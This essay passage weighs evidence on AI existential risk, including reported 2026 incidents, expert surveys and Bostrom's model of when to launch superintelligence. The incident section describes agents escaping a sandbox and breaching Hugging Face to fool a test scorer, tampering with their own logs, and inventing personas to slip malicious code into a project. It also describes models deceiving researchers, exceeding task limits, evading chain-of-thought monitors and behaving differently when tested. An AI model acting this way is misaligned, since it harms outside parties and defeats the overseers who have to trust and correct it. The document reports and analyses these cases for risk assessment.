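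Forecasts with probabilities can be tested, but only slowly. Mowshowitz expects critics to claim that an uneventful 2027 would discredit everyone who warned about that year, but he thinks those who warned should lose only some credibility. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2027 and another gives 1%, they give 70% and 99% chances of no catastrophe. If none occurs, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour the second by about 59 to 41. Several uneventful years would be much stronger evidence, provided the first forecaster didn't keep postponing the predicted date.

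Even this test doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because it depends on someone building superintelligence and they give no year for that. Carlsmith's prediction is easier to check because he expects smaller failures first. If AI became far more capable, ran companies and laboratories for years and hardly ever sought power that nobody had given it, his estimate of the risk should fall.

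Even if Belrose, Pope and Barnett's group are entirely right, they have answered only the fear that AI will have bad goals of its own. A model that had learned ordinary human decency might refuse to help a terrorist, but its owner could train it to comply. It could also put people out of work despite its good values, and those values wouldn't shorten clinical trials.

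## What current AI systems and expert surveys say about the odds

Joseph Carlsmith, who used six premises to estimate a risk of about 5%, expects AI to fail in smaller ways before it fails catastrophically. Several such failures happened in 2026, and investigators described some of them in detail. These failures show how capable agents behave when a task is hard and supervision is poor, although the agents were far weaker than superintelligence. Researchers can survey experts about superintelligence directly, but the answers are only opinions, and a small change in the wording of a question can change them substantially.

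### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased prototype played the leading role. The agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

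OpenAI did not notice for a week. After Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

At OpenAI's request, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they already had a trick for producing the answer to any task, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many news stories had assumed that they were after the answers to their test. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

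An optimist will notice that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that METR's explanation doesn't require them to want power or freedom. OpenAI had also made trouble more likely by running them without the safeguards it uses in public products, giving them unusually long to think, and setting some tasks that may have been impossible. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. If impossible tasks and weak containment caused the breach, fixing both should prevent another.

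A pessimist would be most alarmed by how modest the motive was. Passing a test gave hundreds of agents a reason to break into a company and hide the evidence, much as fetching coffee gave the robot in Stuart Russell's example a reason to avoid being switched off. Nobody designed the July test to see whether agents would attack a third party.

Pessimists seem right about the mechanism, because instrumental convergence is no longer purely hypothetical. But the agents sought only as much power as the test required, and nothing METR found suggests that they planned to keep it afterwards.

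The optimist's remedy may not work on much more capable agents. The agents in this incident were hiding only from an automated scorer, yet OpenAI's engineers took a week to find out. Agents trying to deceive the engineers would presumably be harder to catch. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

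Pessimists also have to extrapolate. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei's warning in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a "botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and far short of permanent control. The same article shows how readily people now suspect AI when systems fail. When computer outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame, but investigators pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network that had run short of capacity.

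### How often does this happen?

We can learn little from one spectacular incident about how often agents misbehave. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July breach. The state alleges that the company admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the state's account and says it has since added safeguards.

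Neither number is a rate. Eighty cases would be one in 12,500 if OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks, and about one in 12 if they had carried out a thousand. The count of incidents may also be rising because more people are using agents, or because more people have been reporting problems since July.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes in its *Incident Report* a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

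In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the agents did real harm.

The 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. An error in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents that had everything they needed behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI says it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

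Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary precautions to keep AI under control, could point out that these precautions worked. A cautious maintainer stopped the code, general security monitoring caught the agent, and staff shut the runs down within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI itself says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Maintainers would need to be more suspicious to catch a more deceptive agent, though they can also use AI to check code. The outcome isn't settled, but the optimistic conclusion holds only if defence improves as fast as deception.

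AISI also doesn't know whether the agents treated the people as real. If an agent treated the scenario as a game, the result may exaggerate how badly it would behave at work. But an agent that mistakes the real world for a test can do as much damage as one that doesn't. In another evaluation, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was given a fictional company to attack, but it reached a real business with a similar name and deleted some of its records. This was one of four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, according to Hindustan Times. In another, a research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off, which suggests that its training had restrained it somewhat, though only after the break-in.

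Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic at first told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked back this claim. Both explanations can be true, because a misconfigured test gives an agent the opportunity to misbehave, and the agent's goals affect whether it does.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

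OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In the tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within the limits of a task, getting permission, and telling the user what it had done (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*).

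This is perhaps the best recent evidence for people who trust companies to behave sensibly. Testers found a fault, and OpenAI gave up a product it badly wanted to sell. It also had a selfish reason to do so, because few businesses want an agent that lies about its work. Steven Pinker has conceded that he didn't expect companies to release products so recklessly, but OpenAI was careful in this case.

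On a pessimistic reading, a model meant to work better alone turned out worse at respecting limits. This was only one model, and earlier and later ones may not have followed the same pattern. But the commercial incentive to fix faults applies only to those that testers or customers can see, so a model that lied more skilfully might have passed.

This worry became more serious in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

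METR could say why the agents attacked Hugging Face because it could read their chain of thought. If later models learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of it, investigators of the next breach may know what the agents did but not why. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will also look safer than it is. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a model with the same score as its predecessor may be worse. He could be right, but the score alone can't show this, since a model might recognise tests and behave just as well everywhere else.

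Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour came from safety training meant to make the model resist "prompt injections", which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

### Evidence that the problem is manageable

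In August 2026, AI agents working as automated alignment researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned. If that result generalises, safety research could speed up along with AI capabilities. That would be a major reason for hope, because the usual fear is that AI becomes more capable while the people trying to make it safe work no faster.

A pessimist can reply that somebody had to know about those ten failures before they could be mitigated. Mitigation also only makes a failure less severe, which may not be enough if a single lapse could be disastrous. The hardest case is a model with bad goals that behaves well in tests, because researchers have nothing to measure. Asking such a model to do alignment research would mean asking it to investigate itself. The result is encouraging about failures that people can recognise and whose fixes they can check, but it supports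 little beyond that.

Anthropic's overall judgement of its own models is also fairly reassuring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had previously rated the risk "very low", but raised the rating because the summer's incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

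Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic argues that its models probably aren't good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If one did, the company thinks its monitoring and other defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends mainly on hidden misalignment being rare.

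If, to use invented numbers, there is a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the defences hold, the chance of failure is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment is instead 20%, the chance of failure is 8%. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking such misalignment is unlikely, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones. Together these would be strong evidence if they were independent, but a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

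Anthropic also asked for an outside opinion, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz summarises them as questioning the company's methods but agreeing that the risk is low. The reviewers call their work fairly lightweight, and they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they kept all of their conclusions. Their agreement is some evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

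Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the company's "low" rating, which covers only the models Anthropic has now, while his estimate covers everything the industry may build in the next ten years.

How long the "low" rating for misalignment stays correct depends on how fast the models change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that rating but objects to Anthropic's separate decision that the new model has not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for a more advanced internal model, but he thinks the two models are reasonably close. Amodei has since delayed the start of the company's next large training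 run until January as a precaution, not because of any incident (HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*).

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. About two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

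Since 68% and 38% add up to 106%, at least 6% of researchers must have held both views, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Using a lower threshold, Grace and colleagues found that 48% of those who expected good outcomes still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. That is about a third of everyone who answered, so it is fairly common for AI researchers to rate both AI's benefits and its dangers high.

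Only about 15% of the people invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results overstate the field's worry. In the most extreme case, where nobody who ignored the invitation would have given extinction a 10% chance, the true share of researchers who would is about 6% instead of 38%. Nothing suggests that the bias was that large, and some people may have declined for reasons unrelated to their views, such as being too busy building AI or tired of the subject. A larger survey with the same response rate would not remove this possible bias.

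The wording of the extinction question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave different versions to different researchers. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 10% for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

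The forecasts of progress were even more inconsistent. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found a larger inconsistency among American college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning.

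It would be silly to argue over whether the field's estimate is 5% or 10%, since researchers gave both answers, depending on the wording. The results are still informative, because however the question was worded, a large share of the people who answered did not regard the risk as negligible.

The survey is also out of date. Its participants answered when GPT-4 was the best model available, before any swarm of agents had carried out a break-in. O'Neill and colleagues mention that between 2020 and April 2026, the predicted date of the first general AI system on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from 2062 to 2032. An earlier date leaves less time for alignment research, though it doesn't necessarily mean greater danger.

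### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to see whether a long discussion would reduce their disagreement. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. All of the worried group were specialists in AI or existential risk, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. For eight weeks they read one another's arguments, debated them and looked for questions that might change their minds.

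The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group still thought such a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did.

The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave a probability of roughly 90% that it would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics doubted that such AI would develop goals that conflicted with people's, or that it would overcome human resistance so soon. They also expected large changes to take longer than enthusiasts think, and wanted strong evidence before accepting a conclusion so far outside normal experience. The worried group thought the past was a poor guide to a world with minds superior to our own, because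 such a world was already far outside normal experience.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low wellbeing. So their disagreement about the risk before 2100 is partly about how soon AI would cause such harm. It may also depend partly on the definition of catastrophe used for 2100, which required extinction or a collapse from which humanity didn't recover. That definition excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI, which many people would call an existential catastrophe.

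The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Even strong evidence may not bring forecasters closer together when their starting estimates are far apart. If an event is ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't, seeing it should raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and a worried forecaster's from 20% to about 71%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the event would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world where AI will cause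 a catastrophe.

The July breach of Hugging Face is probably not even ten times as likely in a world where AI causes a catastrophe as in one where AI turns out fine, because careless testing could produce it in either. The breach is also relevant to only part of the participants' question, since breaking into a company to pass a test doesn't show that an AI could survive without the company that runs it. A sceptic can therefore raise her estimate in response to the breach and still think a catastrophe very improbable.

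Track records don't settle which group should defer to the other either. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3% and specialists put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But when the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, it found no link between people's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

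### Forecasts more than values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first appeared December 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis by a different method. It used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI over eight years. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where the two diverged.

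On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and good systems will help people recover from the failures of bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. By contrast, about a third of the disagreements over AI companions concerned values, because people can agree that a chatbot makes someone less lonely and still dispute whether it provides what friendship does.

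Pinker criticizes fears about AI for depending on long chains of reasoning. The pessimists' chains were longer, but hardly enough to matter, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence could narrow most of the dispute over existential risk. They may be too hopeful, because the same evidence can move two careful forecasters further apart. Their finding about values is also less surprising than it looks, because they sorted people by how large they said a risk was, and arguments about that are naturally about what will happen. Values matter more when people decide how much risk is worth taking, and two people who both put the danger at 5% could disagree completely about that. The guests of one podcast are also an odd sample. Human reviewers checked the models' extraction of the arguments more thoroughly than most readers could check the models'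 classification of thousands of disagreements.

### Public opinion around the world

Public concern about AI varies by country. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the United States and Italy, 50% were more concerned, compared with only 16% in South Korea. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The share of Americans who are more concerned has since risen to 52%.

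A 2024 Ipsos survey that asked a different question found an even wider spread. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80% in Indonesia, but only 39% agreed in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. People in countries that recently grew rich through new technology may reasonably expect more from AI. The samples also differ, because Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries those people tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

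Both surveys asked about everyday AI, so neither measures how many people expect a catastrophe. The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer, finding that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't show that the public is far more frightened than the experts, because it measures concern, while the researchers' median of 5% is an estimate of probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill her children could sensibly tell a pollster that she is very concerned.

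## Weighing risk against benefit for people alive today

Whether a 5% risk of extinction is worth taking depends on what people stand to gain and on which people count. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now argues that the gain could justify risks far above 5%, at least if only people already alive count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out when someone who cared only about those people's lives would launch superintelligence.

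This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, in this case those alive now. The impersonal view also counts people who may never exist, and Bostrom himself used it in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) to argue that even very long delays could be worthwhile. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a sensible outlook, so its implications are worth knowing, but he doesn't claim that it is right.

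### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics, including Roman Yampolskiy, compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home safely, whereas everyone alive today will die even if nobody builds superintelligence. He makes the same point in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that building it would kill everyone. About 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

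He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live for some months, but the small daily risk of death adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once or give many more healthy years. The decision should depend on the odds, on how good those years would be, and on whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

The comparison with heart surgery corrects the mistake of treating a world without superintelligence as free of risk. But a heart patient chooses to risk only his own life, while a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, including grandchildren and others who had no say in the decision.

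### Launching now or never

The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in her early twenties, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody immediately, launching raises expected lifespan when

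(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, people could expect to live another 60 years instead of 1,400, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The argument for accepting enormous risks therefore depends almost entirely on assuming a very large gain in lifespan. Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan would leave the average person about 117 years to live, which gives a limit of about 66%.

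If people went on dying at the present rate for 20 years after a successful launch, while the new treatments went through trials, the limit would fall only from 97% to about 95%. Bostrom's argument therefore depends much more on whether the treatments eventually stop ageing than on how soon they arrive.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. Multiplying years by quality gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would double to 67%, while the limit in the 1,400-year case would rise only to 98.6%.

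Many people say they don't want to live for centuries. For someone who places no value on a longer life, we can set *m*₁ equal to *m*₀, so that only quality of life matters. She should accept up to a 50% risk if life would be twice as good, and none if it would be the same.

Bostrom's *x* is the chance that people die. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable *x*, perhaps 100%. This is correct as arithmetic about lifespans, but survivors who had permanently lost control of their future would have suffered what Carlsmith and many others call an existential catastrophe.

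### Waiting for better odds

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let *P*₀ be the risk today, *s* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* the rate at which people die. A simpler version of Bostrom's model ignores the years people live before the launch and looks only at a person's chance of reaching the long life afterwards. After *t* years she is still alive with probability e^(−*mt*), and the launch succeeds with probability 1 − *P*₀e^(−*st*). Her chance of both is

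e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*st*)).

She should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to this chance than another year of ordinary mortality takes away. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two balance when the remaining risk is

*P*₀e^(−*st*) = *m*/(*m* + *s*).

With 40 years of life expectancy, *m* is 2.5%. If *s* is 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2.5/12.5, or 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, this takes about nine years. She then has about an 80% chance of being alive and an 80% chance of a good launch, so her chance of both is about 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

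In this model, a population that repeated the calculation every year would still launch eventually, because the 20% risk threshold stays the same whenever people begin. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI write, had worried that such a population would postpone the launch forever. Someone who starts at 99%, as Yudkowsky might, waits about 16 years and launches when the risk reaches 20%. Yudkowsky would deny, though, that safety work is reducing the risk by anything close to 10% a year.

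Bostrom's own formula includes the years before the launch, and gives 9.4 years for the same case, with a risk of about 19% at the end. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months. If it starts at 5%, which was the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, there is no reason to wait at all. (One entry in his table is a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he gives 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model got 31.4, and the formula agrees with the reader.)

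Faster safety work can either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. It drops to 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%, because the work is finished sooner. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom's model implies launching immediately, because people would die faster than their odds of surviving the launch improved. The uncomfortable implication is that if researchers make almost no progress on alignment, people should accept an immediate 50% risk to everyone's life. Years of failed research would also be evidence that the problem was harder than people had thought, which would be a reason to raise the estimate of the risk.

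The model also overstates the loss of life from waiting. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. With *m* at 0.8%, the simple version makes it best to launch after about 19 years, at a risk of about 7%. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, assuming a constant 2.5% risk may cut the best wait by almost half.

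### What distant years are worth

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years about 18. In the choice between now and never, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

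Bostrom adds discounting to the timing model, then a better quality of life, then the diminishing value of extra years. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best waits are as follows.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
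| And life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less and less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait here because it makes the benefit smaller. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be far better than life now, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon. Eventually, though, making the new life even better has no further effect. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at once if the risk was above about 34%, because a short wait would still improve the chance of getting it.

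The last row of the table deals with a common intuition. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom describes such caution with a standard formula,

*u* = *L*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where *L* is the amount of life, in discounted QALYs, and a larger *γ* means that extra life loses value faster. He uses a *γ* of 0.26, a typical estimate in health economics. A person with that value would accept the gamble on doubling her life if the chance of winning were above about 60%.

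Many people would want better odds. Someone who insists on a 90% chance of winning has a *γ* of about 0.85. Ignoring discounting, that person should accept a risk of at most 42% in exchange for living 1,400 years instead of 40, while someone with Bostrom's *γ* should accept up to 93%. Nobody can be sure which *γ* is more realistic, because the studies behind his estimate could only cover lifespans that people can imagine having.

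Even in the cautious version of the model, the danger at launch is high. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch in the last row goes ahead with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant risk of extinction each year, and a planner chooses how long to keep running it. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

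For example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Running AI for another year gains them 10% of a year's consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so they should continue. As they grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them while their lives matter as much as ever, so the expected loss rises as a share of consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

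If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, the planner should stop after 40 years. People are then about 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the growth rate and the danger are the same but satisfaction levels off faster, at what economists call a *γ* of 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it was at the start. The planner should then stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

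Bostrom reports that Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers the death rate. Extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life may matter just as much. The medical evidence is therefore more important to this argument than any forecast of national income. Someone who expects AI to bring 20% growth but no great advance against ageing has a much weaker reason to accept the risk than Bostrom's average person.

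### Old people, young people and the poor

No launch date is best for everyone. A woman of 85 may have a 10% chance of dying in the next year. If safety work still reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, her threshold, *m*/(*m* + *s*), is 50%, so she should accept a launch today at that risk. A healthy man of 30 has about a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and should wait for a launch risk of about 1%, at least until he is much older. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable.

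Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this "prioritarian" view favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old are badly off and can't wait for the risk to fall. He considers the reply that a life is full after about seventy years. If so, the old have already had their share, the young have the most to lose from a disaster, and the launch should come much later.

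He rejects this because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This suggests that even sick old people value their time highly, though we can't infer from it whether they would value a six-hundredth year as much.

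The prioritarian argument also assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. One reader on LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and practically no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits, except where it relates to timing. That is a large omission, since his argument is supposed to help a poor woman in a poor country most.

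### A short pause near the end

In the models above, safety work progresses at a steady pace, but Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch. Before that point, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once the system exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, though progress will slow again after they have solved the easier problems.

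In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for 3.6 months, which removes about 30% of it, followed by 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is 1.3 years, by the end of which the risk is about 20%. If it is 20% today, the best pause is about nine months.

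Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By his figures, it would be better in both cases to skip the first five years, if people could, and to pause for 1.3 years at the end.

The advice depends on rates that Bostrom assumed rather than measured. The success of automated alignment researchers in August 2026 slightly supports them. But Bostrom also assumes that tests become more informative as safety improves. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. A system that recognised tests and tried to pass them would fail less often. The pause would then produce reassuring results without making anyone much safer.

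Developing advanced AI quickly could also make it harder to slow down before deploying it. Bostrom says the leading companies are only months apart, so none could pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken unless its rivals paused too. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Children and the survival of humanity

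Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either waiting or hurrying. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandson's sake, but he may want to hurry for hers, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also suggested that AI could explain the world to people who find it baffling, as most people already do. He admitted that he had left one consideration, the wish for humanity to survive, to future work.

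The reply about relatives is reasonable, but this last gap is serious. Another reader calculated the best wait if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, it rises from eight months to 11 years. Each person can still expect about 1,000 years of life, while the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom's short waits are therefore best only if people care almost nothing about future generations.

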